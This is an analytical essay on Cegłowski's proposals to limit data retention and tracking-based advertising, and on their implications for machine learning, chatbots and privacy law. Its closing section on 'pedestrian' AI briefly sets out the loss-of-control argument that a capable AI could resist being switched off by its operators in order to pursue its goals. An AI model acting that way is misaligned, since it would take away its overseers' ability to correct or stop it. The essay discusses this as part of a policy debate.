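Yahoo's return to keeping data for longer suggests that it saw a disadvantage in the shorter period. ClickZ's *Yahoo Flips Decision on Data Retention Time* (2011) reports that the company attributed the change to shifts in its business and in the competition. According to Chiou and Tucker, Yahoo wanted longer records to personalise shopping recommendations and news, and repeat searches would not measure the effect on these services.

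Later research gives this some support. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, also used Yahoo's search data, and found that having more data on each user helps an algorithm learn more from users in general. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2023), in *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?*, trace the difference in quality between Google and a small search engine to rare queries, which would suffer most if data were kept only briefly. Chiou and Tucker mention that a fifth of the searches Google received each day had not appeared in the previous 90 days, and suggest this as a reason why old data may not help much. But some of those searches had presumably appeared before then, and only a longer log would help with them.

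A 90-day limit would probably leave results for common searches almost unchanged and make results for rare ones somewhat worse. Allowing companies to keep queries with no link to a person would reduce the loss, but would need care because the queries themselves can reveal who made them. In 2006 AOL published "anonymous" search logs, and reporters identified a 62-year-old widow in Georgia from her searches.

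Cegłowski cited Google as evidence that limits were feasible. Monsees and McGriff (2019), in *Introducing auto-delete controls for your Location History and activity data*, announced that users could have Google delete their records after 3 or 18 months. Less than a week later, Cegłowski told the Senate that this showed businesses built on surveillance did not need to store data permanently, and that such limits should apply to the whole industry.

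The announcement shows that Google could build the deletion system. It is weak evidence of what using the system for everyone would cost the company, because Google could expect most people never to open the setting. The later defaults are better evidence. In 2020, Google began deleting new accounts' web and app activity after 18 months by default, and new YouTube histories after 36 months, but left existing users' settings unchanged (*Keeping your private information private*). In 2023, it cut the default for location history to three months and began moving the records onto users' own phones (*Updates to Location History and new controls coming soon to Maps*). Google thus chose about the same period as Cegłowski for one of the most revealing kinds of data, though users can still extend it or turn deletion off.

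### Ad networks that forget

The tracking ban would let a site choose advertisements based only on the content of the page and what the site itself knows about the visitor. Networks such as Google's AdSense could still deliver the advertisements, but could not store any user data from one request to the next. A network could not follow someone from a shoe shop's site to a newspaper's, or tell that it had shown the same person the same advertisement ten times that day. Cegłowski said the ban would destroy much of the advertising industry, which he counted as a benefit, and that it would merely return the web to how it was in 2004. It would also remove much of the incentive to use bots to steal people's browsing histories.

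The ban on tracking by ad networks is hard to reconcile with the rule against sharing behavioural data. If a car magazine tells a network that a visitor has read six reviews of electric cars, it is giving behavioural data to a third party, which the fourth fix forbids and the fifth seems to allow. The two are compatible only if "sharing" excludes passing data to a company that must delete it at once. Websites that rent their servers from someone else would need the same exception.

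The 2015 version leaves a larger gap for platforms such as Facebook. If a woman joins a Facebook group for expectant parents, Facebook can use that first-party data to show her advertisements for prams, because it is the site she is visiting. It may even keep the data beyond 90 days, since she arguably provided it herself by joining. A small parenting blog that she reads for the first time has no data about her except which page she opened. A pram maker that used to reach her on the blog through a tracking network would then have a good reason to move its advertising money to Facebook.

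The ban would still hurt Facebook a little, because it could no longer collect data from its buttons and trackers on other sites. But it would hurt smaller companies more. Cegłowski told the Senate that Europe's GDPR had similarly strengthened Google and Facebook against their smaller rivals.

Cegłowski (2017) partly closes the gap in *Build a Better Monster*, a talk he gave in Philadelphia that restates the programme. He estimated that the two companies controlled about 65 percent of a $60 billion market. He now wanted networks to choose advertisements by page content alone, and companies to delete behavioural data after "weeks, not years". The ban on selling that data would expressly cover acquisitions and bankruptcy. Otherwise, a buyer of a whole company might argue that it is not a third party.

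If these measures were not enough, Cegłowski would break up Facebook, separating at least its social features from its news feed. He needed a further measure like this because the page-content rule in the 2017 text applies to ad networks, while Facebook sells the advertising space on its own pages. Even if the rule covered Facebook, the company's software picks posts to suit each reader, so an advertisement that matched the posts would also match the reader's profile. Splitting off the news feed would help only if the new company could not access the social data.

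### Would publishers earn more?

Cegłowski said that sites with niche content might be able to support themselves through advertising again. This is plausible, because an advertiser that cannot track people has to go to a site such as an angling magazine's to find anglers. With tracking, it can find the same anglers on a celebrity gossip site and pay less.

Cegłowski told the Senate that after the GDPR took effect, the *New York Times* cut off all ad networks in Europe and ran only advertisements it had sold directly. Its advertising revenue rose significantly, and he concluded from this that surveillance-based advertising offers publishers no advantage and may harm them.

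The original report, Digiday's *After GDPR, The New York Times cut off ad exchanges in Europe* (2019), supports the facts better than the conclusion. It relies on one executive, Jean-Christophe Demarta, who gave no revenue figures for Europe. There was no comparison group, so revenue might have grown faster with tracking. Demarta suggested that advertisers may have wanted the brand more than the targeting. According to AdExchanger's *New York Times Will Pull Programmatic Ads From Mobile App Next Year* (2019), when the newspaper decided to drop open-market advertisements from its mobile app as well, it expected to lose single-digit millions of dollars and to make up for the loss with subscriptions.

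ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank, objected that few publishers could follow the *Times*'s example. It quoted another *Times* executive, who said that the company's approach depended on six million subscribers and millions more registered readers whom it could identify, and that local papers did not have that option. This targeting uses first-party data. The 2015 proposal would allow it, but a rule limiting all advertising to page content would not.

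Larger studies give widely different estimates of what a cookie is worth to a publisher. Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019), in *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues*, analysed millions of advertisements from one week at one large media company. After adjusting for other differences between visitors with and without a cookie, they found that a cookie raised the publisher's revenue by about 4 percent, or 8 cents per thousand advertisements on a base of roughly $2.

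Johnson, Shriver and Du, in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, used an ad exchange's records to study Americans who had opted out of behavioural advertising through an industry scheme. Publishers earned 52 percent less from them, according to INFORMS's *Researchers Find that Cookies Increase Ad Revenue for Online Publishers*. Google, which has an obvious interest, treats the 4 percent figure as the outlier and cites another study that put the loss at 37.5 to 66 percent.

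Part of the disagreement comes from which readers lack a cookie. In the opt-out study, only 0.23 percent of American ad impressions came from people who had opted out, and people who go to that trouble may differ from other readers in ways that matter to advertisers. The results also depend on whether a study counts what advertisers pay or what publishers receive. EFF, an American digital rights group, says that when *Guardian* staff bought advertisements in their own newspaper in 2016, the newspaper received as little as 30 percent of the money. If untracked advertisements need fewer middlemen, advertisers can pay much less for them while publishers lose only a little.

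A more basic problem with using any of these figures to predict the effect of a ban is that they all compare people whom advertisers can track with people whom they can't. Suppose advertisers spend $100 on 100 readers, or $1 each. Then 20 readers block tracking. Advertisers pay 50 cents for each of them and spread the remaining $90 over the other 80, at about $1.13 each. A researcher would find that blocking cuts a reader's value by 56 percent, yet publishers as a group still receive $100. If all 100 readers block tracking, advertisers have no trackable readers to switch to. The researcher couldn't tell from the 56 percent figure whether advertisers would still spend $100, or would pay 50 cents for each reader and spend the other $50 on television or on a platform with its own data.

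*Privacy Interventions and Publishers' Revenues* (Kircher, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) found signs that advertisers move money to where they can still track people. Apple began blocking third-party cookies in all iPhone browsers in September 2020. The researchers sampled 100,000 ad impressions a month at random from January 2020 to October 2021 and used Android phones for comparison. Revenue per impression fell on iPhones and rose on desktop computers, where advertisers could still track most people, but both effects faded. If some of the money also moved to Android, the comparison exaggerates the fall on iPhones. The data don't cover publishers' total income.

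The recovery in iPhone revenue is good for publishers but not clearly for privacy. Kircher and colleagues think it happened because the industry developed other ways to track people. That supports Cegłowski's choice to regulate the database, since Apple blocked one method of collection and companies apparently found another. It also means the recovery does not show how publishers would manage without any tracking.

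Kircher and colleagues cite research showing that creators made considerably fewer children's videos after YouTube stopped targeting advertisements on them. This was the closest thing to a full ban, because advertisers could not move to other children whom they could still track. The result counts against Cegłowski's hope for niche publishers, though advertisers could still spend their money on targeted advertisements beside videos for adults, which his ban would also have prevented.

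### Do free services depend on tracking?

Ashutosh Bhagwat, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, thinks a ban would leave social media companies no option but to charge their users. He notes in *Privacy, Big Data, and Free Speech* (2025) that Meta, the owner of Facebook, made about 99 percent of its nearly $135 billion revenue in 2023 from advertising. *Economic and Fiscal Impacts of AB 566* (2025), the business lobby CalChamber's case against a Californian bill on opting out of tracking, predicts fewer free websites and less varied content if many people opt out.

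A platform can sell advertisements without profiles, as newspapers and broadcasters did for decades, so it would not have to charge users. Bhagwat argues more persuasively that if each advertisement is worth less, a platform with fixed costs has to show more of them, which makes the service worse. Research cited by Kircher and colleagues found that the GDPR hardly changed the amount or quality of content on websites, but many sites did not comply with it, so the finding is only mildly reassuring about a stricter law. A ban on tracking might well shrink some free services and fill others with more advertisements. Cegłowski himself expected the ban to eliminate much of the industry.

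In the United States, such limits also face a constitutional obstacle. Bhagwat expects courts to accept most rules that make platforms delete user data. But in 2023 a federal court blocked a California law that would have stopped companies from profiling children by default, and he thinks the ruling was almost certainly right under current free-speech doctrine. A ban covering adults would be even harder to defend.

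### The law and the browsers in late 2026

No major jurisdiction has adopted either of Cegłowski's rules in full. The GDPR lets companies keep personal data only as long as their purpose requires, but it sets no number of days, so each company initially decides how long it needs the data. The EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from targeting advertisements at minors by profiling them, and from targeting anyone based on sensitive data such as health or religion. It does not ban targeting adults based on their other browsing data.

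Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, addresses the advantage of the largest firms by requiring them to get consent before combining personal data from their separate services. Meta responded in 2023 by offering Europeans a choice between accepting tracking and paying €9.99 a month. The European Commission fined it €200 million in April 2025, and Meta then agreed to add a free version with advertisements that are less personalised from January 2026.

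The proposed GDPR article on automatic privacy choices is part of the Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025. The Omnibus would require websites to respect a user's refusal for six months, though media companies could ignore the automatic signals. But it would also narrow the definition of personal data for companies that cannot identify the person concerned, which could exempt some ad networks from the rules.

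The bill in the US Congress closest to Cegłowski's proposed ban was the Banning Surveillance Advertising Act of 2022, which would have allowed advertisements based on page content and stopped most other targeting. It never came to a vote. California passed a bill, over CalChamber's opposition, that requires browsers from January 2027 to offer a setting with which users can tell every site not to sell or share their data. Each user still has to make that choice, but can do so in one step.

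Safari and Firefox already block most third-party tracking cookies by default. Google announced in 2020 that Chrome, the most widely used browser, would drop third-party cookies too. It postponed the change several times, abandoned it in July 2024, and in April 2025 also gave up a plan to ask users whether they wanted to keep the cookies. Chrome users can still block them, but they have to find the setting.

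## What the proposals imply for machine learning and AI

Cegłowski meant the 90-day limit to allow machine learning. In the 2015 talk on Idle Words, he said companies could keep training speech recognition and "their stupid overhyped neural networks" on behavioural data, as long as they did not keep the data forever. A neural network makes predictions by doing arithmetic with millions or billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, to improve the predictions. Programmers call the finished network a model.

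Suppose a man searches for early signs of Parkinson's disease. The search company logs the query on day 0, uses the log to train a model on day 60, and deletes the log on day 90. On day 400 the company still uses the model to choose search suggestions and advertisements.

Because of the limit, a hacker who breaks in on day 400 cannot find the man's search, a court cannot demand it, and a company that buys the business cannot read it. But the weights still reflect whatever the model learned from his search and millions of others. If people who look up these symptoms often shop for walking aids a year later, the company can apply that pattern to him on day 400, and to people who had never used the service as of day 0. It could also train its next model to imitate this one, which would preserve the pattern long after the log was deleted.

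A retention limit burdens companies less than it seems to, because a company no longer needs its training data once training has finished, as Cegłowski pointed out in his 2019 Senate testimony. In *Build a Better Monster* (2017), he named advertising and machine learning as the two motives for collecting so much data. A company that can train on everything it gathers in 90 days still has the machine learning motive.

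Lawmakers could close part of the gap fairly easily. Many recommendation systems keep a separate row of numbers summarising each customer's tastes, and a law could treat that row as behavioural data and make the company delete it. Applying the limit to weights that reflect all customers would be harder. The company would have to delete the model in the example on day 90, after using it for 30 days. It would have to delete a model trained on a full 90 days of records on the day training finished, which would take away the freedom to train that Cegłowski wanted to leave.

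### Whether a model contains its training data

The testimony's addendum on machine learning compares training to a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Cegłowski wrote that inspecting a model's weights reveals nothing about its training data, and that nobody can run the model backwards to reconstruct its input. If he is right, someone whose searches were used to train a model has little reason to fear that it will reveal them.

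Later research undermined this reassurance. A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. If a passage appeared often enough in training, the model's best prediction at each step may be the word that came next in the original, so someone who types the opening can get the rest. Researchers call this memorisation. They have recovered names, contact details and long passages by running language models forwards from the right starting text, without having to run anything backwards. Cegłowski was still right that nobody can read a list of contents off the weights. This makes memorisation harder to rule out, because failing to extract a text is only weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised it.

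Models memorise text that is repeated in their training data far more readily than text that appears only once, so they are much more likely to memorise the lyrics of a hit song than one person's search query.

Cegłowski had told the Senate that the status of such models under the GDPR was unclear. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish regulator requested, partly answers the question. National regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. It qualifies only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain it through queries, even by accident. They must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Whether the model on day 400 still holds personal data therefore depends on how hard it is to extract that data, and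 the date the company deleted the log is not enough to decide this.

If the model is not anonymous, a second company that uses it should check whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the developer trained it unlawfully and then made it anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running it and that the earlier violation should not affect its later use. Regulators can still act against the training. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* lists fines, temporary limits and erasure of the unlawfully processed data among their powers. But a company could still profit by training a model unlawfully, anonymising it afterwards and paying a fine smaller than the model's value.

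Two courts considered what models contain in November 2025, a week apart, though both cases concerned copyright, not privacy. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, the High Court accepted that an "article" in copyright law can be intangible, so a model could in principle be an infringing copy. The judge found that this model was not one because its weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy", as quoted by Sookman (2025) in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*. The judge also found it irrelevant that the developers had stored copies of the pictures during training.

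The Munich Regional Court ruled the other way in a case about song lyrics brought against OpenAI by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the court found memorised lyrics to be reproductions both inside the model and in its answers to users. A copyright exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data but not the training itself. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's output and considered the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be chance.

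Neither ruling is final. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, according to Tobitt (2025), and argues that something can be an "infringing copy" even if nobody made an actual copy. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the Munich case as pending at the higher regional court.

The two judgments conflict less than they appear to, because the Munich court had seen the model output the lyrics. They also settle little about privacy, since copyright protects an author's expression, while data protection law covers facts about people. A model could disclose a man's Parkinson's disease in a new sentence without infringing any copyright.

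### Making a model forget

The testimony also says that nobody can "untrain" a model to remove the influence of a specific part of its input. This was too strong even in 2019, because a company can delete a record from its training data and retrain the model from scratch. But retraining a large model is extremely expensive, and the 90-day limit can prevent it. If the man with the Parkinson's search asks on day 400 to have his data's influence removed, the company has already deleted the other records it would need to rebuild the same model without his.

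Machine unlearning is the search for ways to remove a record's influence from a model with less computation than full retraining. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2019) describes one of the best-known methods, which divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions. With ten equal parts, deleting a record means retraining at most one model, or about a tenth of the work. This removes the record's influence, but each model learns from less data, and the company must still keep the training data.

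For language models, researchers more often use unlearning methods, which adjust a trained model's weights until it stops giving the unwanted answers. Experiments published in 2025 suggest that this often hides information without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues tested methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. After unlearning, the models retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. When the researchers stored the weights with less precision, a routine way to make a model smaller, the figure rose to 83 percent, probably because the methods change the weights only slightly and rounding cancels the change. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, by Xu and colleagues, found that a little further training could also bring back apparently forgotten material.

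This is a new form of soft deletion, and users are even less able to detect it than in an ordinary database. A promise to remove a person's information from a model would need a test that outsiders could repeat, including after the model is compressed or retrained.

American regulators have instead made companies delete models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, but it kept them. It also used users' photos to develop face recognition. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required it to delete the photos and the face recognition models it had developed with them. In 2022 the commission imposed similar terms on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission.

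A law can therefore be enforced before unlearning works reliably. But these orders punished companies for breaking the rules, and would be a poor response to ordinary deletion requests. If one in ten thousand of a service's 100 million users asked for deletion each year, the company would receive about 27 requests a day, and it could not scrap a model for each. A workable right to delete would require the company to erase the stored data promptly and train its next model without it. Regulators could reserve orders to destroy models for companies that never had a right to the data.

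### Inferring what people withhold

Even perfect forgetting would not stop a company from inferring a fact that someone never disclosed. Cegłowski credited this argument to the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci and illustrated it with a jigsaw puzzle. Someone who has every piece but one can see the shape of the gap and usually guess what belongs there. Companies hold so much data about whole populations that they can fill in what one person withholds.

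His example was an algorithm that infers an anxiety disorder from a list of purchases. American health privacy law protects the diagnosis in a doctor's file, but he asked whether it also protects the inference, and what should happen if the inference is only fairly certain, or if the algorithm predicts an illness the person does not have yet. He cited a 2017 study in which an algorithm found signs of depression in people's Instagram photos before they were diagnosed, and outperformed doctors. His description slightly overstates the result, because the study had only 166 participants and its figure for doctors came from earlier research on other patients.

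Inferences can also cause harm when they are wrong. Suppose 50 people in every 1,000 have an anxiety disorder, and an algorithm correctly classifies 90 percent of those who have it and 90 percent of those who don't. It will flag 45 people with the disorder and 95 without it, so about two thirds of those it flags don't have it. The retention limit can weaken the right to download in such cases. If a company labels a woman anxious because of her purchases and deletes the purchase records on day 90, she cannot download them to dispute the label when she discovers it on day 400.

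In 2017, Cegłowski still defended the storage principle. By 2019, he also wanted rules on use because of the inference argument, including rules on the use of algorithms that companies train on their data. He said this would first require far more openness from the companies. He had previously called machine learning "money laundering for bias". For example, a lender barred from considering race can train a model on past decisions, and the model can reject the same people based on their postcode and shopping. Cegłowski told the Senate that using an algorithm should not excuse a lender from the laws against discrimination.

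Rules on how data is used have a practical advantage, because a regulator can compare how a lender treats similar applicants without understanding the weights in its model. But the comparison requires knowing or estimating the applicants' race, so enforcing this protection may mean collecting or inferring data that another is meant to keep out of company files.

Deletion is still worthwhile, partly because AI makes old records more useful. In *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, the writer Patrick McKenzie discusses the roughly four million suspicious-transaction reports that an American financial crime agency receives each year. The agency reads almost none of them. Software that can read them for almost nothing removes the protection that came from having too few readers. Cegłowski's limit would not cover a government archive like this, but AI makes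 a company's unread logs more revealing in the same way.

### Chatbots and the six fixes

Conversations with AI assistants are as hard to classify as search queries, which Cegłowski counted as behavioural data. Someone who asks a chatbot about a hand tremor reveals at least as much as someone who searches for it. But many users want to keep their old conversations, so an automatic 90-day limit would cause the same trouble as it would for shopping carts.

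The right to delete fits better, but it can conflict with a court's demand for evidence. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the copyright case that the *New York Times* and others had brought against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The order did not cover business customers who had arranged for OpenAI to keep no logs of their conversations, and the duty to save new conversations ended that September. Cegłowski's right to delete has no exception for evidence in a lawsuit, so a court would have had to decide which rule prevailed. The case also complicates his idea of fining companies that break privacy promises, because OpenAI stopped deleting on a judge's orders.

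In August 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude, asked users of its consumer services whether it could train models on their new conversations. It chose to extend its retention period from 30 days to five years for those who agreed, about twenty times Cegłowski's 90-day limit, and kept it at 30 days for those who declined. Users can change their minds later, but this does not remove their data from models Anthropic has already trained. If Anthropic had made the kind of binding promise Cegłowski proposes, it could still have offered the new terms, but it would have had to honour the old ones for anyone who had not accepted the change.

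Advertising in AI assistants is a harder test for the proposals. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, though not at first in the EU or the United Kingdom. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in the free version and cheapest subscription of ChatGPT in the United States. OpenAI matches the advertisements to the topic of the conversation and, if the user allows personalisation, to earlier conversations. It says advertisers do not see what users write.

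The 2015 ban on third-party ad tracking would permit all of this, because each company uses first-party data. The stricter 2017 version allows ad networks to use only the content of the page, but in a chatbot that content is the conversation. A newspaper can show an advertisement for a debt adviser to everyone who reads an article about debt. If a woman tells a chatbot about her own debts, the same advertisement is just as "contextual", yet it depends on what she has confided. A rule for assistants would have to restrict the subjects that advertisers can target, or keep advertisements out of some conversations.

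Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertisements, but it left open the option to reconsider. A legally binding privacy promise would not have allowed it to reconsider.

### "Pedestrian" AI and the loss of control

In *Notes From An Emergency*, a talk given in Berlin, Cegłowski (2017) complained that the technology industry's leaders debated how to make a godlike AI benevolent and neglected "the more pedestrian AI they are introducing into every area of people's lives". He had made the case at length in *Superintelligence*, a 2016 piece on Idle Words that attacks the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name. He said the urgent questions were how people could use machine learning to exploit other people and how carelessness could build immoral behaviour into automated systems. He also saw a direct link to surveillance, because if the way to improve AI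 is to add more data, anyone who believes AI will decide humanity's future has a reason to record as much as possible.

Cegłowski's arguments against the danger itself are uneven. Bostrom holds that a highly intelligent machine could pursue a very simple goal, such as making paper clips, even if this harmed everyone. Cegłowski replied that complex minds probably have complex motivations, but people do too, and some of them have still seized power. He also argued that programmers who cannot build a secure webcam will not get a superintelligence's ethics right on the first attempt. This is a good reason to distrust a safety plan, but it also implies that the machine would be more dangerous if somebody built it anyway.

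A better argument in the Idle Words talk is that AI had succeeded by training fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data. Such a system has no obvious part that it could keep rewriting to make itself smarter, and improving it would require retraining it on more data.

People who take loss of control seriously reply that a machine can be dangerous without being self-aware or rewriting its own weights. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after being switched off, so a capable system could resist its operators without malice. Cegłowski likened AI researchers to atomic scientists so worried about igniting the atmosphere that they forgot they were building a bomb, but this comparison can also support the concern about loss of control. The Manhattan Project's physicists did calculate whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and they were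 right to check, although the bomb was the more immediate problem.

AI has advanced greatly since 2016. By late 2026, AI systems often completed software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and they did a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. Because AI can now be improved partly through research done by AI, the argument that improvement requires only more data is weaker. Everyday problems are still as urgent, and a government can work on them as well as on those raised by advanced AI.

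Cegłowski's proposals address only some of these problems. They directly cover personal data that goes into a model or comes out of one. After the 2019 revision they also begin to cover inference, and the penalties he wanted for directors would make someone answerable for what a company's algorithms do. But a model trained entirely on published chemistry could help somebody make a poison without breaking any of the six rules. The right to go offline would let a household disconnect a speaker from the network, but the model that answers through it would keep running in the company's data centre.
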